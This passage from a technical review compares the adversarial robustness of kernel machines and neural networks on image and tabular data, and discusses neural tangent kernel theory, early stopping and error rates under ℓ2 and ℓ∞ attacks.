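Most pixels in KMNIST and QMNIST images are close to 0 (background) or 1 (ink), which makes ℓ∞ perturbations easier to resist. If every pixel were exactly 0 or 1, rounding would undo any perturbation smaller than 0.5. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, also found ℓ∞ robustness easier to achieve on mostly binary data such as MNIST. High robust accuracy on such images may therefore be a poor guide to robustness on photographs.

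On CIFAR-10, the kernel machines' advantage was much smaller. Yadav and colleagues tested five pairs of classes, such as dogs and ships. The kernel machines beat a fully connected network on four pairs, by up to 4 points. LeNet, a convolutional network, did about as well as the kernel machines under ℓ2 attacks and better under ℓ∞ attacks. This does not fit the researchers' general statement that kernel machines were consistently more robust than convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

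Tables of measurements gave mixed results too. For these, Yadav and colleagues used an attack that keeps each altered record plausible, for example by respecting relationships between columns. With a budget of 0.01, the accuracies were:

| Dataset | Fully connected network | Laplacian or Gaussian ridge regression | Learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 42.0% | 31.1% | 63.5% |
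| Bank marketing | 84.3% | 85.7% | 75.0% |
| Adult income | 64.2% | 51.2% | 38.0% |

No method performs best on all three. The percentages count only records that remained valid after the attack, so the test may have differed slightly between models.

Earlier results were less encouraging for kernels in general. Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, found that kernel classifiers and neural networks are non-robust in similar ways. Yadav and colleagues note that this work used linear and Gaussian kernels, and attribute their own better results to the Laplacian kernel and careful tuning. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* (2016) likewise found the choice of kernel crucial in experiments on spam and malicious PDF files. These findings make it hard to generalize about the robustness of kernel machines as a class.

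None of the accuracies above is certified. For a two-class kernel machine with a Gaussian kernel, a verifier such as SDVer could prove some predictions safe and show how much of the measured robustness is real.

### What neural tangent kernels add

The neural tangent kernel lets researchers study very wide networks as kernel machines. In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) used it to construct attacks that transfer to real networks and to separate robust from non-robust features. They obtained features from the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix, which contains the kernel values between all pairs of training images. This decomposition does not depend on the norm that limits the attacker.

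With the square loss, training first fits features with large eigenvalues, which also add less to the RKHS norm. If the training labels have a component of size c along a feature with eigenvalue λ, fitting that component exactly adds c²/λ to the squared norm. For c = 1, that is 0.01 when λ = 100 and 100 when λ = 0.01. Stopping early therefore leaves out the features that would increase the norm most. Tsilivis and Kempe observed that robust features tend to appear early in training, and *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) later proved a version of this for neural tangent kernels.

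Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, studied early stopping for regression with noisy labels. Their attacker may move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to r, and they measure the expected value of the largest squared error. If the true function has smoothness s (roughly, the number of derivatives it has) and the inputs have d coordinates, the best achievable error with n training examples is of order

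r^(2·min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d)).

More data shrinks only the second term. Networks in the neural tangent kernel regime reach this rate if training stops at the right time. If training continues until the model fits every noisy label exactly, the error under attack diverges. With some specially constructed kernels, the expected error without an attack can still approach zero, so good accuracy on clean data does not rule out this failure.

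The divergence arises partly because, as the training set grows, more training inputs fall within the attacker's reach, and the attacker can move to the one with the noisiest label. If 1,000 inputs are within reach and the label noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the largest upward error among them is typically about 3.2.

The divergence also occurs under ℓ∞ attacks, because the ℓ∞ cube with ε = r contains the whole Euclidean ball of radius r. To apply the error rate to ℓ∞ attacks, we set r = ε√d so that the Euclidean ball contains the cube. When s is at least 1, the rate's first term becomes dε², which is 784ε² for a 28×28 image.

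The theorem holds d fixed while n grows, so training inputs eventually surround every test input. In a dataset of 60,000 images, the nearest training image is usually much farther away than the attacker can move the test image, and few labels are wrong. These differences may explain the apparent conflict between the theorem and the robustness of kernel ridge regression, which can fit its training data almost exactly. Real networks also depart from the theory because their kernel changes during training. *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (Loo, Hasani and colleagues, 2022) examines this change for both ordinary and adversarial training.
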